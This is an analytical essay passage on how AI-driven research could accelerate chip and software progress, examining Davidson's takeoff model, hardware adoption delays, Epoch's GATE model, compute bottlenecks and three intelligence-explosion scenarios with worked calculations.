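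The estimate also covers only a period when physical limits were still far away. The Full Takeoff Model therefore reduces r towards zero as FLOP per dollar approaches an assumed maximum.

### Why higher spending works slowly

Because progress depends on the total of all past research, it responds slowly when companies start to raise their spending faster. Suppose annual research spending has grown by 5% a year for a long time. All past spending then adds up to 20 years' worth at the current rate. If annual spending now starts to grow by 17% a year, the growth rate of the cumulative total after t years is

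e^(0.17t) ÷ (20 + (e^(0.17t) − 1) ÷ 0.17)

The top of this fraction is annual spending, and the bottom is everything spent so far, both as multiples of annual spending at the start. With returns of five, FLOP per dollar grows five times as fast as the cumulative total:

| Years after the change | Growth of annual spending | Growth of cumulative spending | Doubling time of FLOP per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
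| 0 | 17% | 5.0% | 2.8 years |
| 2 | 17% | 6.3% | 2.2 years |
| 5 | 17% | 8.4% | 1.7 years |
| 10 | 17% | 11.8% | 1.2 years |
| 20 | 17% | 15.7% | 0.9 years |

Growth of the cumulative total passes 10% only after a little more than seven years. Davidson's simulation gives about eight years. Davidson chose 17% by looking at past research booms. American spending on defence research grew by 15% a year from 1950 to 1962, and on space research by 36% a year from 1954 to 1966. ASML's research budget grew by 17% a year from 2016 to 2021.

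A sudden jump in the amount of research raises FLOP per dollar much faster than a gradual increase does. If research became ten times as large overnight and stayed at that level, the cumulative total of research would double in two years, and FLOP per dollar would rise 32-fold. But progress would then slow. Growth of the cumulative total would jump from 5% to 50% a year, drop to 25% after two years, and return to 5% after 18 years.

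This matters for AI because a company can copy a trained system as often as its computers allow, whereas human researchers take years to train. Automation could therefore make the amount of research jump. Davidson worries that the model is too conservative in this respect, because human spending in the model can grow faster but can't jump.

Ten times as much research in the same year brings less than ten times the progress, because teams duplicate each other's work and some steps have to wait for others. The model includes a penalty for this, which Davidson lists as the third most important parameter for how quickly AI goes from automating 20% of cognitive tasks to all of them.

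### How AI adds to hardware research

In a simplified version of the model, the yearly amount of hardware research depends on physical equipment, people and AI:

research = equipment^0.3 × people^(0.7 × (1 − f)) × AI computing power^(0.7 × f)

Here f is the share of cognitive tasks that AI has automated, and AI computing power means effective compute, which includes gains from better software. The 0.3 is the best guess in *Takeoff speeds report* for the share of research that AI can't replace because it needs equipment, such as machines for testing materials and new designs.

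If effective compute grows by 100% a year and AI does a quarter of the cognitive tasks, AI adds 0.7 × 0.25 × 100% = 17.5% a year to the growth of research, about as much as Davidson expects from rising human investment. If AI does all the cognitive tasks, it adds 70% a year.

Even then, past research slows the response. If the growth rate of annual research switches from 5% to 70%, the annual growth rate of cumulative research exceeds 10% after 13 months but takes five years to reach 50%.

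Growth in FLOP per dollar can also speed up further growth. Suppose AI does all the cognitive work, the equipment stays the same, and every improvement reaches the research computers immediately. When cumulative research doubles, FLOP per dollar rises 32-fold, so the same budget runs 32 times as much AI. Yearly research then rises by a factor of 32^0.7 ≈ 11. The next doubling requires twice as much research as the last one, but research is 11 times faster, so it takes less than a fifth of the time.

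Progress keeps accelerating in this way as long as 0.7 × r is greater than 1, which requires r to be above 1.43. Davidson's estimate of 5.2 and the lower estimate of 2.4, from Nvidia's research alone, both exceed this threshold. He calls this acceleration a hardware singularity, because FLOP per dollar would in theory become infinite within a finite time. In reality, returns would fall as designs approached physical limits, and the time needed to make the chips would slow progress long before that.

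### How much unlimited AI labour could do

In the simplified formula, enough AI can make research arbitrarily fast on the same equipment, which is unrealistic because a million AI researchers can't all use one test machine at once. The full model limits how far AI can make up for missing equipment. Davidson's "wild guess" is that unlimited AI labour with no additional capital would speed up hardware research about 100-fold.

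*Description of the Full Takeoff Model* explains that the model uses a standard economic formula with a constant elasticity of substitution, called CES. A simple version for research is

research speed = (0.3 × E^ρ + 0.7 × A^ρ)^(1/ρ)

E is the amount of equipment and A the amount of cognitive work, both as multiples of today's level. The parameter ρ determines how well cognitive work can replace equipment, and the more negative it is, the worse the replacement. If equipment stays at today's level, the formula gives these speeds:

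| ρ | 10 times the cognitive work | 100 times | 1,000 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 5 | 25 | 126 | No limit |
| −0.25 | 4.3 | 13.5 | 31 | 123 |
| −0.5 | 3.7 | 7.3 | 9.6 | 11 |
| −1 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |

A value of ρ near −0.25 gives roughly Davidson's hundredfold limit, while −0.5 gives only an elevenfold limit. No existing data can settle which value is closer to the truth, because nobody has observed research with a thousand times as much thinking per machine.

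Even at −0.25, a thousand times as much cognitive work makes research only about 31 times as fast, so the limit of 100 matters less than it seems until there are enormously many AI researchers.

A hundredfold speedup in developing new manufacturing processes looks implausible without more equipment. It would cut a 90-week series of six learning cycles to about six days, but a single wafer takes 13 weeks in the fab. Better ideas could reduce the number of cycles, but not below one. Such a speedup is more plausible for chip architecture, because engineers can test most of it in simulation. The average speedup for hardware research as a whole would depend on how much of the remaining progress comes from each, and that share would change as the easy architectural gains ran out.

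The amount of equipment wouldn't stay fixed for long either if AI and robots could make more. *The AI Industrial Explosion* uses data on 398 sectors of the American economy to calculate how fast industrial capital could reproduce itself with current production methods. With factories used as much as they are now, it finds a continuous growth rate of 0.61 a year, or a doubling every 1.1 years. If research equipment grew at that rate, the limit it sets on research speed would also double every 1.1 years.

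But that is an average over the whole economy, and chip research needs some of the most specialised machines in the world. ASML plans to make 30% more EUV machines each year, which would double its output only every 2.6 years, and chipmakers want nearly all of those machines for production.

### The one-year adoption delay

Davidson's best guess for the hardware adoption delay, the time from a research result to chips on sale, is one year. He considers values from zero, for new designs that an existing factory can print almost immediately, to 2.5 years, for improvements that need a new factory. The one-year figure averages over both kinds. If the two delays were exactly zero and 2.5 years, an average of one year would mean that 40% of improvements need a new factory.

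The delay doesn't include the months or years that a new design then needs to become a large share of the world's computing power.

A reader objected that rapid progress could make the delay much longer, because companies such as ASML might have to build factories of their own before they could equip new fabs. Davidson agreed, and also agreed that longer delays would make software more important relative to hardware.

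Evidence from recent chips also suggests that one year is too short for the average delay. One year fits a finished design on an existing node, since Nvidia's Rubin took at least 12 months from tape-out to first shipments. A delay of zero is therefore unrealistic even for a design that needs no new fab. A new fab takes three to five years to reach its planned output, which is longer than 2.5 years. If 60% of improvements take one year and the other 40% take four, the average delay is 2.2 years.

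That average leaves out the time engineers need to turn a research result into a finished layout, which was 12 to 16 months for Jalapeño, including architecture work. Some ideas take far longer. TSMC worked on nanosheet transistors for more than 15 years before putting them into production.

Delays could also be shorter. Chipmakers often build a fab while they are still developing the process it will use, so much of the construction time doesn't add to the delay. AI could speed up much of the design work, and companies would pay more to save weeks if each week were worth more. Two years seems a reasonable central figure for today's industry, but once AI has made design much faster, an improvement that needs only a new chip layout could arrive in about a year.

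### A delay inside a feedback loop

How much difference does a year make? A much simpler model than Davidson's can answer this. Let x be the computing power per dollar of the chips that run the AI researchers, and suppose that spending and software stay the same. Improvements arrive in proportion to the research done L years earlier, which depended on the chips of that time:

x′(t) = a × x(t − L)

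The left side is the yearly increase in x, and a is the productivity of research. Without a delay, x would simply grow at the continuous rate a. To find the growth rate with a delay, suppose that x grows as e^(rt), where r is now a growth rate and not the returns to research. The chips of L years ago were worse by a factor of e^(rL), so

r = a × e^(−rL)

The growth rate r appears on both sides because faster growth makes the chips of L years ago worse compared with today's. A computer can solve the equation numerically:

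| Productivity of research (a) | No delay | 3 months | 1 year | 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 3.8 | 1.75 | 1.10 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.4 | 3.4 | 2.0 |

With a one-year delay, making research ten times as productive raises the growth rate from 0.57 to 1.75 a year, so computing power per dollar rises 5.7-fold each year instead of 1.8-fold. With a three-month delay, the same improvement raises the growth rate from 0.82 to 3.8 a year, and computing power per dollar rises about 46-fold each year.

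Shortening the delay therefore becomes more valuable as research speeds up. At a = 1, cutting the delay from one year to three months makes growth 1.4 times as fast. At a = 10, the same cut makes it 2.2 times as fast. Without the feedback loop, this cut would give buyers only a one-time gain.

The numbers are illustrations, not forecasts. The equation leaves out diminishing returns, physical limits and the time it takes to replace old chips, all of which would slow growth. It also leaves out software and spending. If AI made software ten times as efficient, the existing chips could do ten times as much research without waiting for a factory.

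### Why an average delay can mislead

An average delay can be a poor guide when some improvements arrive much sooner than others. Suppose that 60% of improvements arrive at once and 40% after 2.5 years, which gives Davidson's average of one year. The equation becomes

r = 0.6a + 0.4a × e^(−2.5r)

At a = 1, growth is 0.67 a year, only slightly above the 0.57 for a uniform one-year delay. At a = 10, it is 6.0, compared with 1.75. The gap widens because the fast improvements keep speeding up further improvements, while the slow ones arrive too late to have much effect.

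Hardware improvements can't be instant, so the real gap is smaller. If 60% of improvements take one year and 40% take four, growth at a = 10 is 1.44, whereas a uniform delay of 2.2 years, the same average, gives 1.03. In this case, the delay for redesigned chips on existing nodes matters far more than the delay for new fabs.

However, the equation assumes that improvements never run out, and the quick gains from lower precision and less overhead are limited. Once those gains became scarce, progress would depend more on new processes and factories, which have longer delays. Hardware progress could therefore speed up quickly at first through better designs, then slow down within a few years, even if AI kept improving.

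### Why a fixed delay prevents infinite growth

A fixed delay also rules out the infinite growth that a hardware singularity would involve in theory. Suppose research becomes so powerful that computing power, x, grows at a rate proportional to x². Without a delay, the equation is x′ = x². Starting from x = 1, it gives x = 1 ÷ (1 − t), which becomes infinite after one year.

With a one-year delay, the equation is x′(t) = x(t − 1)². During the first year, all improvement comes from chips that were already in use before the start. If these all had x = 1, then x rises steadily from 1 to 2. Progress in the second year depends only on the chips of the first year, which never exceeded 2, so it has to be finite as well. The same argument works for each following year:

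| Years | No delay | One-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 1 | Infinite | 2 |
| 2 | – | 4.3 |
| 3 | – | 13 |
| 4 | – | 78 |

This holds for any fixed delay, however short, and for any finite rate of improvement. But growth can still become extremely fast. In the example, computing power per dollar rises sixfold in the fourth year and would rise far more in the fifth. So even if a delay mathematically rules out infinite growth, people may not have much time to react.

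The delay also fails to keep growth finite if progress shortens it without limit. Suppose the first generation of chips takes a year, the next six months, the next three months, and so on. Infinitely many generations then fit into two years, because 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2. If each generation doubles computing power per dollar, it becomes infinite at the end of the second year. If the delay instead stops falling at three months, only four generations fit into those two years, and computing power per dollar rises 16-fold.

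One reviewer of Davidson's study raised this point about AI deployment in general, arguing in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* that growth can become infinite only if the delay between an advance and its use approaches zero. The reviewer thought it plausible that delays such as the time needed to reorganise work would shrink towards zero as AI approached human-level ability, but wanted Davidson to defend that assumption openly.

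The assumption of a near-zero delay is much harder to defend for chips. AI could eliminate much of the time that wafers spend waiting between machines, but the hundreds of processing steps would still take time. Getting the delay close to zero would require a way of making processors that doesn't build them up layer by layer.

### What the full model predicts

Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* describes the website where readers can change the model's assumptions, including the hardware adoption delay. Epoch AI coded the model and ran 10,000 simulations with different parameter values. Davidson reports these median doubling times for the years before AI can readily automate all cognitive tasks:

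| Years before full automation | Doubling time of FLOP per dollar | Doubling time of software efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.1 years | 2.9 years |
| 5 | 2.7 years | 2.4 years |
| 2 | 1.2 years | 1.2 years |
| 1 | 0.3 years | 0.2 years |

In these simulations, hardware progress speeds up almost as much as software progress, despite the delay. This is partly because every source of AI progress helps hardware research. When software improves or companies spend more, more AI researchers can work on chips straight away, without any new hardware.

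A doubling every 0.3 years, or a continuous growth rate of 2.3 a year, still seems too fast. If better chips were the only thing speeding up research, the equation above would require a productivity of a = 2.3 × e^2.3 = 23 with a one-year delay, and about 370 with a delay of 2.2 years. Software and spending could supply some of that. But with a one-year delay, the newest designs would be ten times as good as the chips just going on sale, so companies would have little reason to buy those chips unless they needed them immediately.

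The hardware assumptions may matter little for Davidson's question about the speed of the transition. Neither the returns to hardware research nor the adoption delay is among the seven parameters he found most important. A laboratory can enlarge a training run by using a bigger share of existing chips, and it can improve its software, so full automation may arrive before faster hardware research has had much effect. The hardware delay matters more after that, when the question is how quickly fully automated research can increase the world's computing power.

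### GATE, a model without a delay

Epoch AI's own growth model, *GATE* (2025), treats hardware differently. Its equation for progress without physical limits is

growth of H = θ × H^(−φ) × R^λ

H is hardware efficiency, in FLOP per year per dollar, and R is current spending on hardware research. The constant θ sets the overall pace, φ measures how much harder research becomes as hardware improves, and λ is the penalty for doing more research at once.

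This equation is nearly the same as Davidson's rule. If λ is 1, it implies that H is proportional to cumulative research raised to the power 1/φ. A φ of 0.2 therefore corresponds to returns of five, and higher spending takes effect as slowly as in the earlier example.

*GATE* then slows growth as H approaches a maximum, multiplying it by the fraction of the distance that remains on a logarithmic scale. If the best possible hardware were 1,000 times as efficient as today's, growth would fall by a third after a tenfold improvement and by two thirds after a hundredfold one.

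The equations in *GATE* contain no delay between research and new chips. Each purchase gets the hardware efficiency that research has reached at that moment. Hardware improvements apply only to newly bought chips, while software improvements apply to the whole stock.

*GATE* instead represents slow factories by making fast expansion expensive. The cost of new computing power rises more than proportionally with the amount a company adds in a year. With illustrative values for the two cost parameters (1 and 3), each chip costs 2.3 times the normal price if the company doubles its stock within a year, and 4.3 times if it triples it.

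Scarcity does raise prices, and Davidson's model leaves this out. But paying more can't remove the wait for new fabs, so *GATE* will tend to make the gains from a sudden increase in spending arrive too early, especially if the increase is larger than existing fabs can handle.

*GATE* also removes 30% of the computing stock each year to account for both broken hardware and obsolescence. At that continuous rate, only 17% of a year's purchases would be left after six years, compared with 95% at the Delta supercomputer's replacement rate for H100s. The 30% rate is much closer to the rate at which resale prices fall than to the rate at which chips fail.

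This exaggerated loss has a moderate effect while sales grow quickly. If sales of computing power grow 2.5-fold a year, a 30% annual loss makes the stock about a quarter smaller than if every chip kept running. If sales double only every three years, the same loss makes the stock less than half as large.

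## How software improvement differs

A better algorithm can run on millions of installed chips within months of being invented, and sometimes within days, because nothing has to be manufactured and copying a program costs almost nothing. If AI takes over both software and hardware research, software progress will therefore probably speed up first. Researchers disagree about how much software can improve without new chips, because testing new algorithms takes computing power.

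### From an idea to a model in use

Researchers usually test a new idea on small models first, and a test can take as little as a few hours on one chip. If the idea works, they try it on larger models, since some methods help only at a certain scale. The next step depends on what they want to improve.

A company can install faster code for running an existing model without any training, once it has checked that the model still works as before. Post-training improves an existing model through extra training or gives it better tools and prompts. Davidson and colleagues think a company could implement and test some of these improvements in a day. They cite an Epoch AI estimate that selected improvements are equivalent to using 5 to 30 times more training computation. A new method for the main training stage takes much longer because the company has to train a new model, which can take three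 months or more, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026).

The company then tests the new model. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of research on self-improving AI, warns that testing may become more expensive. But the company's own researchers can use the model before the public does, so *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) counts the delay from an improvement to when it makes research more productive. Davidson's growth model leaves out the time it takes to train and deploy AI.

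| Step | Better AI software | Better AI chip on an existing process node |
|---|---|---|
| Developing the idea | Roughly days to months of experiments | Usually 18 to 36 months of design |
| Getting a usable version | Days for faster code or some post-training, 3 months or more for a new model | About a year from tape-out to volume shipments |
| Making another copy | Copying files | Making and installing another chip |
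| Reaching half of the computing power in use | Possibly days after release | 9 to 15 months after the first sales |

Suppose a company finds a way to run its model with half the computation. Once it has installed the new code, all its chips can do twice as much of this work. By contrast, a new chip with twice the computing power per dollar raises the average across all installed chips by only 60% after a year, even if sales grow 2.5-fold annually.

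Software doesn't always spread this quickly. A company may keep a new algorithm secret, whereas Nvidia sells its new chips to many companies. And some software works only on new hardware. New number formats, which need both new software and new hardware, took three to four years to spread.

Software progress can also shorten its own delay. If a new training method needs half the computation, the same chips can train an equally capable model in six weeks instead of three months. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls the time that one cycle of such a feedback loop takes the generation time. He argues that a period of faster-than-exponential growth would probably end once developers could no longer shorten the generation time.

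### Three feedback loops

Davidson and colleagues distinguish three ways in which AI could help to produce better AI. It could improve software, improve the technology of chips, or (with robots) build more chips. They estimate how likely each loop is to make progress accelerate by itself once AI does all the work in it, and how much it could add to effective compute before reaching physical limits:

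| Feedback loop | Main delay | Chance of acceleration | Room for growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About 3 months to train a new model, less for post-training | 50% | 10¹² |
| Chip technology | Months to bring new technology into fabs, then many months to make the chips | 65% | 10⁶ |
| Chip production | Years to build new fabs | 80% | 10⁵ |

The chance of acceleration rises to 75% for software and chip technology together, and to 90% for all three loops. The chances and the room for growth are rough judgements, as Davidson and colleagues say, and the percentages leave out regulation and conflict.

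The estimate for software starts by comparing AI training with human learning. Davidson and colleagues suppose that the first AI at the level of top human experts takes 10²⁹ FLOP to train, while a human brain does about 10²⁴ FLOP as it learns. Matching the brain would therefore improve efficiency by a factor of 10⁵. They guess that a further factor of 10⁷ might be possible, with very wide uncertainty.

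They expect current chip technology to improve by a factor of about 100. Reaching the full 10⁶ would require approaching Landauer's limit, a physical minimum for the energy that ordinary computation uses. The energy available on Earth limits chip production. Capturing all of the Sun's output would add another factor of 10⁹.

None of these limits is close at present rates. If software efficiency triples every year, a 10¹²-fold gain takes 25 years. If computing power per dollar grows by 40% a year, a 100-fold gain takes 14 years and a 10⁶-fold gain takes 41 years.

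Chip production is the most likely to accelerate because the argument for it is simple. If robots can build everything needed to make more robots, twice as many robots can build twice as much. Any improvement in the robots then accelerates growth, unless raw materials become too hard to obtain. This loop mainly increases the number of chips. It raises computing power per dollar only if the robots make chips cheaper to produce, or if the larger supply forces chip companies to accept lower margins.

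Davidson and colleagues expect AI to automate software research first, because the work is entirely digital and AI companies can collect data on how their own staff do it. Hardware researchers do more varied work, test it physically, and often pass on their knowledge through apprenticeship. TSMC's unexpected failure with its HSQ insulator supports this view. Chip production would come last because it needs capable robots.

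### Higher returns or shorter delays

Hardware research seems to have much higher returns, at about five, than software research. For software, Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate that doubling the cognitive input doubles output 1.2 times, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6.

These two figures aren't directly comparable. The hardware figure includes everything companies spend on research, including equipment. The software figure includes only thinking, with computing power held constant. Chan and colleagues point out that returns are lower when only labour increases. The outputs also differ, since the software estimate adjusts for kinds of progress other than efficiency.

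A fairer comparison counts only the cognitive work in hardware research. If that work accounts for 70% of the research, as in Davidson's growth model, then doubling it alone gives about 5.2 × 0.7 = 3.6 doublings. Using only Nvidia's research, which gave returns of 2.4, the result is 1.7. Both results are still higher than the 1.2 for software, but the gap is much smaller than with the original 5.2.

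*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) counts all the inputs to software, including computing power for experiments. It estimates that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both tripled each year, which gives returns of about one. Adding inputs should raise the returns, so it is odd that this is lower than the 1.2 for cognitive input alone. The studies use different data and definitions, so their estimates are too imprecise to settle whether software returns are above or below one.

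Hardware also responds more slowly because past hardware research adds up to about 20 years of work at the current rate. If software research effort triples every year, past software research adds up to only 11 months of work at its current rate, so companies can double the total much sooner.

Suppose that research effort in both fields becomes ten times as large overnight and then keeps growing at its old rate. With returns of one for software and five for hardware, progress compares with what would have happened anyway as follows:

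| Time since the jump | Extra gain in the newest software | Extra gain in the newest chip designs |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 4.8-fold | 2.7-fold |
| 1 year | 7-fold | 6-fold |
| 2 years | 9-fold | 22-fold |
| 5 years | 10-fold | 239-fold |

Software gets most of its extra gain within a year, and users get it within months of its discovery. The chip designs eventually gain far more, but the first of them might take about two years to reach buyers. The example is optimistic for both fields because it multiplies every input by ten, and AI can supply ten times as much thinking much sooner than ten times as many chips for experiments.

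### How fast software has been improving

Hardware progress and competition also make AI cheaper to use, so Gundlach and colleagues had to separate their effects from those of better algorithms. They used models that anyone can download and run, because competition should keep the price of running these models close to the cost of running them. They then divided the yearly fall in the price of reaching a given benchmark score by the improvement in hardware. The remaining improvement was about threefold a year from April 2024 to November 2025.

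Estimates for training are similar or higher. Cunningham and colleagues list one estimate of threefold a year for the main training stage, and estimates of 3.5-fold and tenfold a year for all the software involved in training. On a logarithmic scale, even threefold a year is about three times as fast as the growth in computing power per dollar, which has been 40% to 49% a year.

Some of this software progress depended on bigger computers. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that algorithms for the main training stage improved 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. Chan and colleagues give the example of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which helps much more in large training runs than in small ones. If companies stopped getting more chips, software would probably improve more slowly too.

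Chan and colleagues also calculate how much progress could accelerate if AI did all the software research. In their model,

time for the next doubling = 2^(β − λ) × time for the last doubling

The parameter λ measures how strongly progress responds to more research effort, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Averages of earlier estimates give λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so each doubling of software quality takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress reaches ten times its initial speed after about 17 months.

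This is probably too fast. A λ of 1.40 means twice as many researchers make 2.6 times as much progress per month, but researchers working at the same time tend to duplicate each other's work. If λ and β were both half as large, the returns (λ ÷ β) would be the same, but reaching ten times the pace would take 32 months.

The calculation also leaves out the time needed to train a model. At ten times the initial pace, software efficiency would double every two weeks. By the end of a three-month training run, the newest methods would be about 100 times as efficient as those used at its start. Companies could keep up that pace only with much shorter runs or with improvements that don't require a new model.

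Simulations that hold computing power constant give more moderate estimates. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, a study from Forethought, the research organisation where Davidson works, finds that AI progress averaged over a year could easily be more than three times as fast as recently, and potentially more than ten times as fast. It rules out progress 30 times as fast without a major new approach to AI.

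### AI systems that choose experiments

Researchers can get more out of the same chips by choosing better experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well AI models do this on eight open-ended tasks, in areas such as selecting training data and fine-tuning models. The model under test proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI agent wrote the code and ran it on one H100. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing time. Twenty-four human experts worked with the same agent and limits, and the best human attempt at each task served as the standard.

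The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient with computing time as the best experts (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). The efficiency of leading models has doubled every 3.0 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before then. The quality of their final results improved more steadily, doubling every 14.6 months over the whole period.

A doubling every three months is a 16-fold increase per year, while the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year. If this doubling carried over to the largest AI projects, better experiments would contribute far more to software research than new chips. But the doubling can't last indefinitely on any one task. If an expert needs 20 equally long experiments to find a good solution, even a perfect researcher would need one to produce it, and so could be at most 20 times as efficient.

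The tasks were also easier than much of the work at AI companies, because scoring was quick and reliable and the models didn't have to decide which problems were worth solving. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the efficiency of the two models they tested roughly halved, although the drop wasn't statistically significant. None of the 540 final model submissions they classified had a component that was new to the literature. Neither did any of the experts' submissions, so the tasks may not have required one.

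Models do worse at judging whole projects. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested models on choosing between pairs of proposals for AI safety research. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for agreement among researchers. The result comes from a different model and a different field, but it suggests that AI may learn to run a research project long before it can choose one.

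### Whether software research has to wait for chips

If a company suddenly has a million AI researchers but only enough chips to test a hundred ideas at a time, most of the ideas have to wait. Buying more chips means waiting through the usual hardware delays. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calls this bottleneck one of the strongest objections to the idea that software progress could accelerate by itself. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024, while the final training of released models took 10%.

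In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how well researchers' work can replace computing power. This is measured by the elasticity of substitution, σ. When wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing power, a cost-minimising company will use σ% more computing power per researcher. If σ is above 1, adding researchers can keep speeding up research on the same chips, but if it is below 1, there is a limit to how much they can speed it up.

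Their estimate of σ depended heavily on how they measured computing power. It was 2.58 when they counted the total amount, and −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero, when they counted the number of experiments close in size to the largest models. If labour and computing power initially have equal weight and AI increases labour a hundredfold, research becomes about 35 times as fast when σ is 2.58, but no faster when σ is zero.

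The answers differ because computing power became much cheaper relative to wages, while the cost of a large experiment rose faster than wages. Companies used far more computing power per employee, as one would expect if it can replace labour. But they also spent a growing share of their money on large experiments despite the rising cost, which suggests that they had no good substitute for them. More efficient algorithms don't solve this problem in Whitfill and Wu's model. They make experiments cheaper, but companies use them to train more capable models, which require experiments as expensive as the old ones.

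The data are too weak to decide between the two answers, with only 27 observations, one per company per year. Whitfill and Wu also had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption determines their estimate of how many large experiments a company can run, which is one of the two inputs they wanted to compare. They warn that it could make the estimate near zero badly wrong. The 90% figure for OpenAI would mean nine times as much computing for experiments as for final training, not a third as much, though the two sources may define research differently.

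Chan and colleagues, who include Davidson, also call the evidence mixed, but they see ways around the problem. Researchers can already predict some results for large models from very small experiments, and AI might improve these predictions. Some improvements to algorithms need no experiments. Chan and colleagues also expect that progress would slow dramatically if AI companies had a tenth as many researchers. This suggests that labour matters today, but the next tenfold increase in labour could still help much less than the last.

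Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, show that predictions of software progress depend heavily on whether computing power is counted as an input to research. If it accounts for two thirds of research productivity, doubling labour alone increases research by only 26% (2^(1/3) = 1.26). This cuts the returns to labour by about two thirds, to below one, so software progress would slow down unless companies got more chips. Several models avoid this problem by leaving out computing power, including Chan and colleagues' 17-month calculation and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), which acknowledges that the need for experiments could hold back progress.

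Cunningham and colleagues instead looked at how much AI already helps with research. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. In their model, software progress sustains its own acceleration if one more point on this index makes research at least 15% more productive. Anthropic's engineers reported that AI made them four times as productive, after the company's models had gained 16 points in a little over a year. That is about 9% per point, well below the threshold, and Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers overestimated the effect. But they also think the effect per point is growing, so the past average may understate what the next models will contribute.

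Jaffe and Sherburn extended this model to include better choice of experiments. If AI directed all research, software progress would sustain its own acceleration under most of the assumptions that Cunningham and colleagues consider realistic. If a third of research spending still went to human researchers, progress would sustain its acceleration under only about half of those assumptions, and under none of them if experiments took more than about 30% of spending. The calculation assumes that gains measured on one chip also apply to the largest projects.

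AI can therefore probably speed up software research considerably on existing chips, but it is much less certain whether the acceleration could sustain itself for years. An AI company could help settle the question by giving some teams more AI researchers and others more computing power, then comparing their progress.

### Three scenarios

Davidson and colleagues describe three scenarios that they find fairly plausible:

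| Scenario | Software | Hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual | Better software and better chip technology together can't make progress accelerate | AI and robots also have to build more chips, so growth starts slowly and becomes extremely fast later |
| Bumpy | Efficiency surges, then slows after a gain of about 1,000-fold | Growth starts fairly slowly after the surge and becomes extremely fast later |
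| Rapid | Efficiency rises a million-fold or more, within months | New technology shortens the delays before software slows down |

At a threefold improvement each year, software takes more than six years to improve 1,000-fold and more than twelve to improve a million-fold. Davidson and colleagues estimate that 1,000-fold more effective compute brings about as much improvement as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

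In the gradual scenario, progress depends on how many fabs and lithography machines companies have already ordered. Society would have more warning than in the other two scenarios, because the construction sites would be visible long before the chips arrived.

The bumpy scenario would open a large gap between software and hardware. Suppose the surge lasts through 2030, and the resulting AI systems need three months to design a much better chip. If production takes another year, buyers get the first of these chips in spring 2032. Improvements that need a new fab would arrive around 2034 or later. Until 2032, buyers could only buy chips that people had mostly designed before the surge.

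Computing power per dollar could even fall in the meantime. If each chip can do 1,000 times as much AI work as before, companies will pay much more for it, as in the earlier example of a severe shortage. Buyers would then get fewer FLOP per dollar, even though each FLOP would do far more useful work.

The bumpy scenario fits the current evidence best, though not by much. AI is already good at small software experiments, which makes a surge plausible. But large experiments and training runs still need chips, and that need could stop the surge well before software reaches its physical limits.

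The rapid scenario also requires AI to shorten the delays in hardware. In the simple feedback model for chips, if research is ten times as productive, computing power per dollar grows threefold a year with a two-year delay and 14-fold a year with a six-month delay.

AI could quickly reduce design time and waiting time in the fab. Larger reductions would need new machines and new kinds of factories, which companies would have to build with the machines and factories they already have. So even after a million-fold gain in software, the first round of these improvements would take much of the time that hardware improvements take now.
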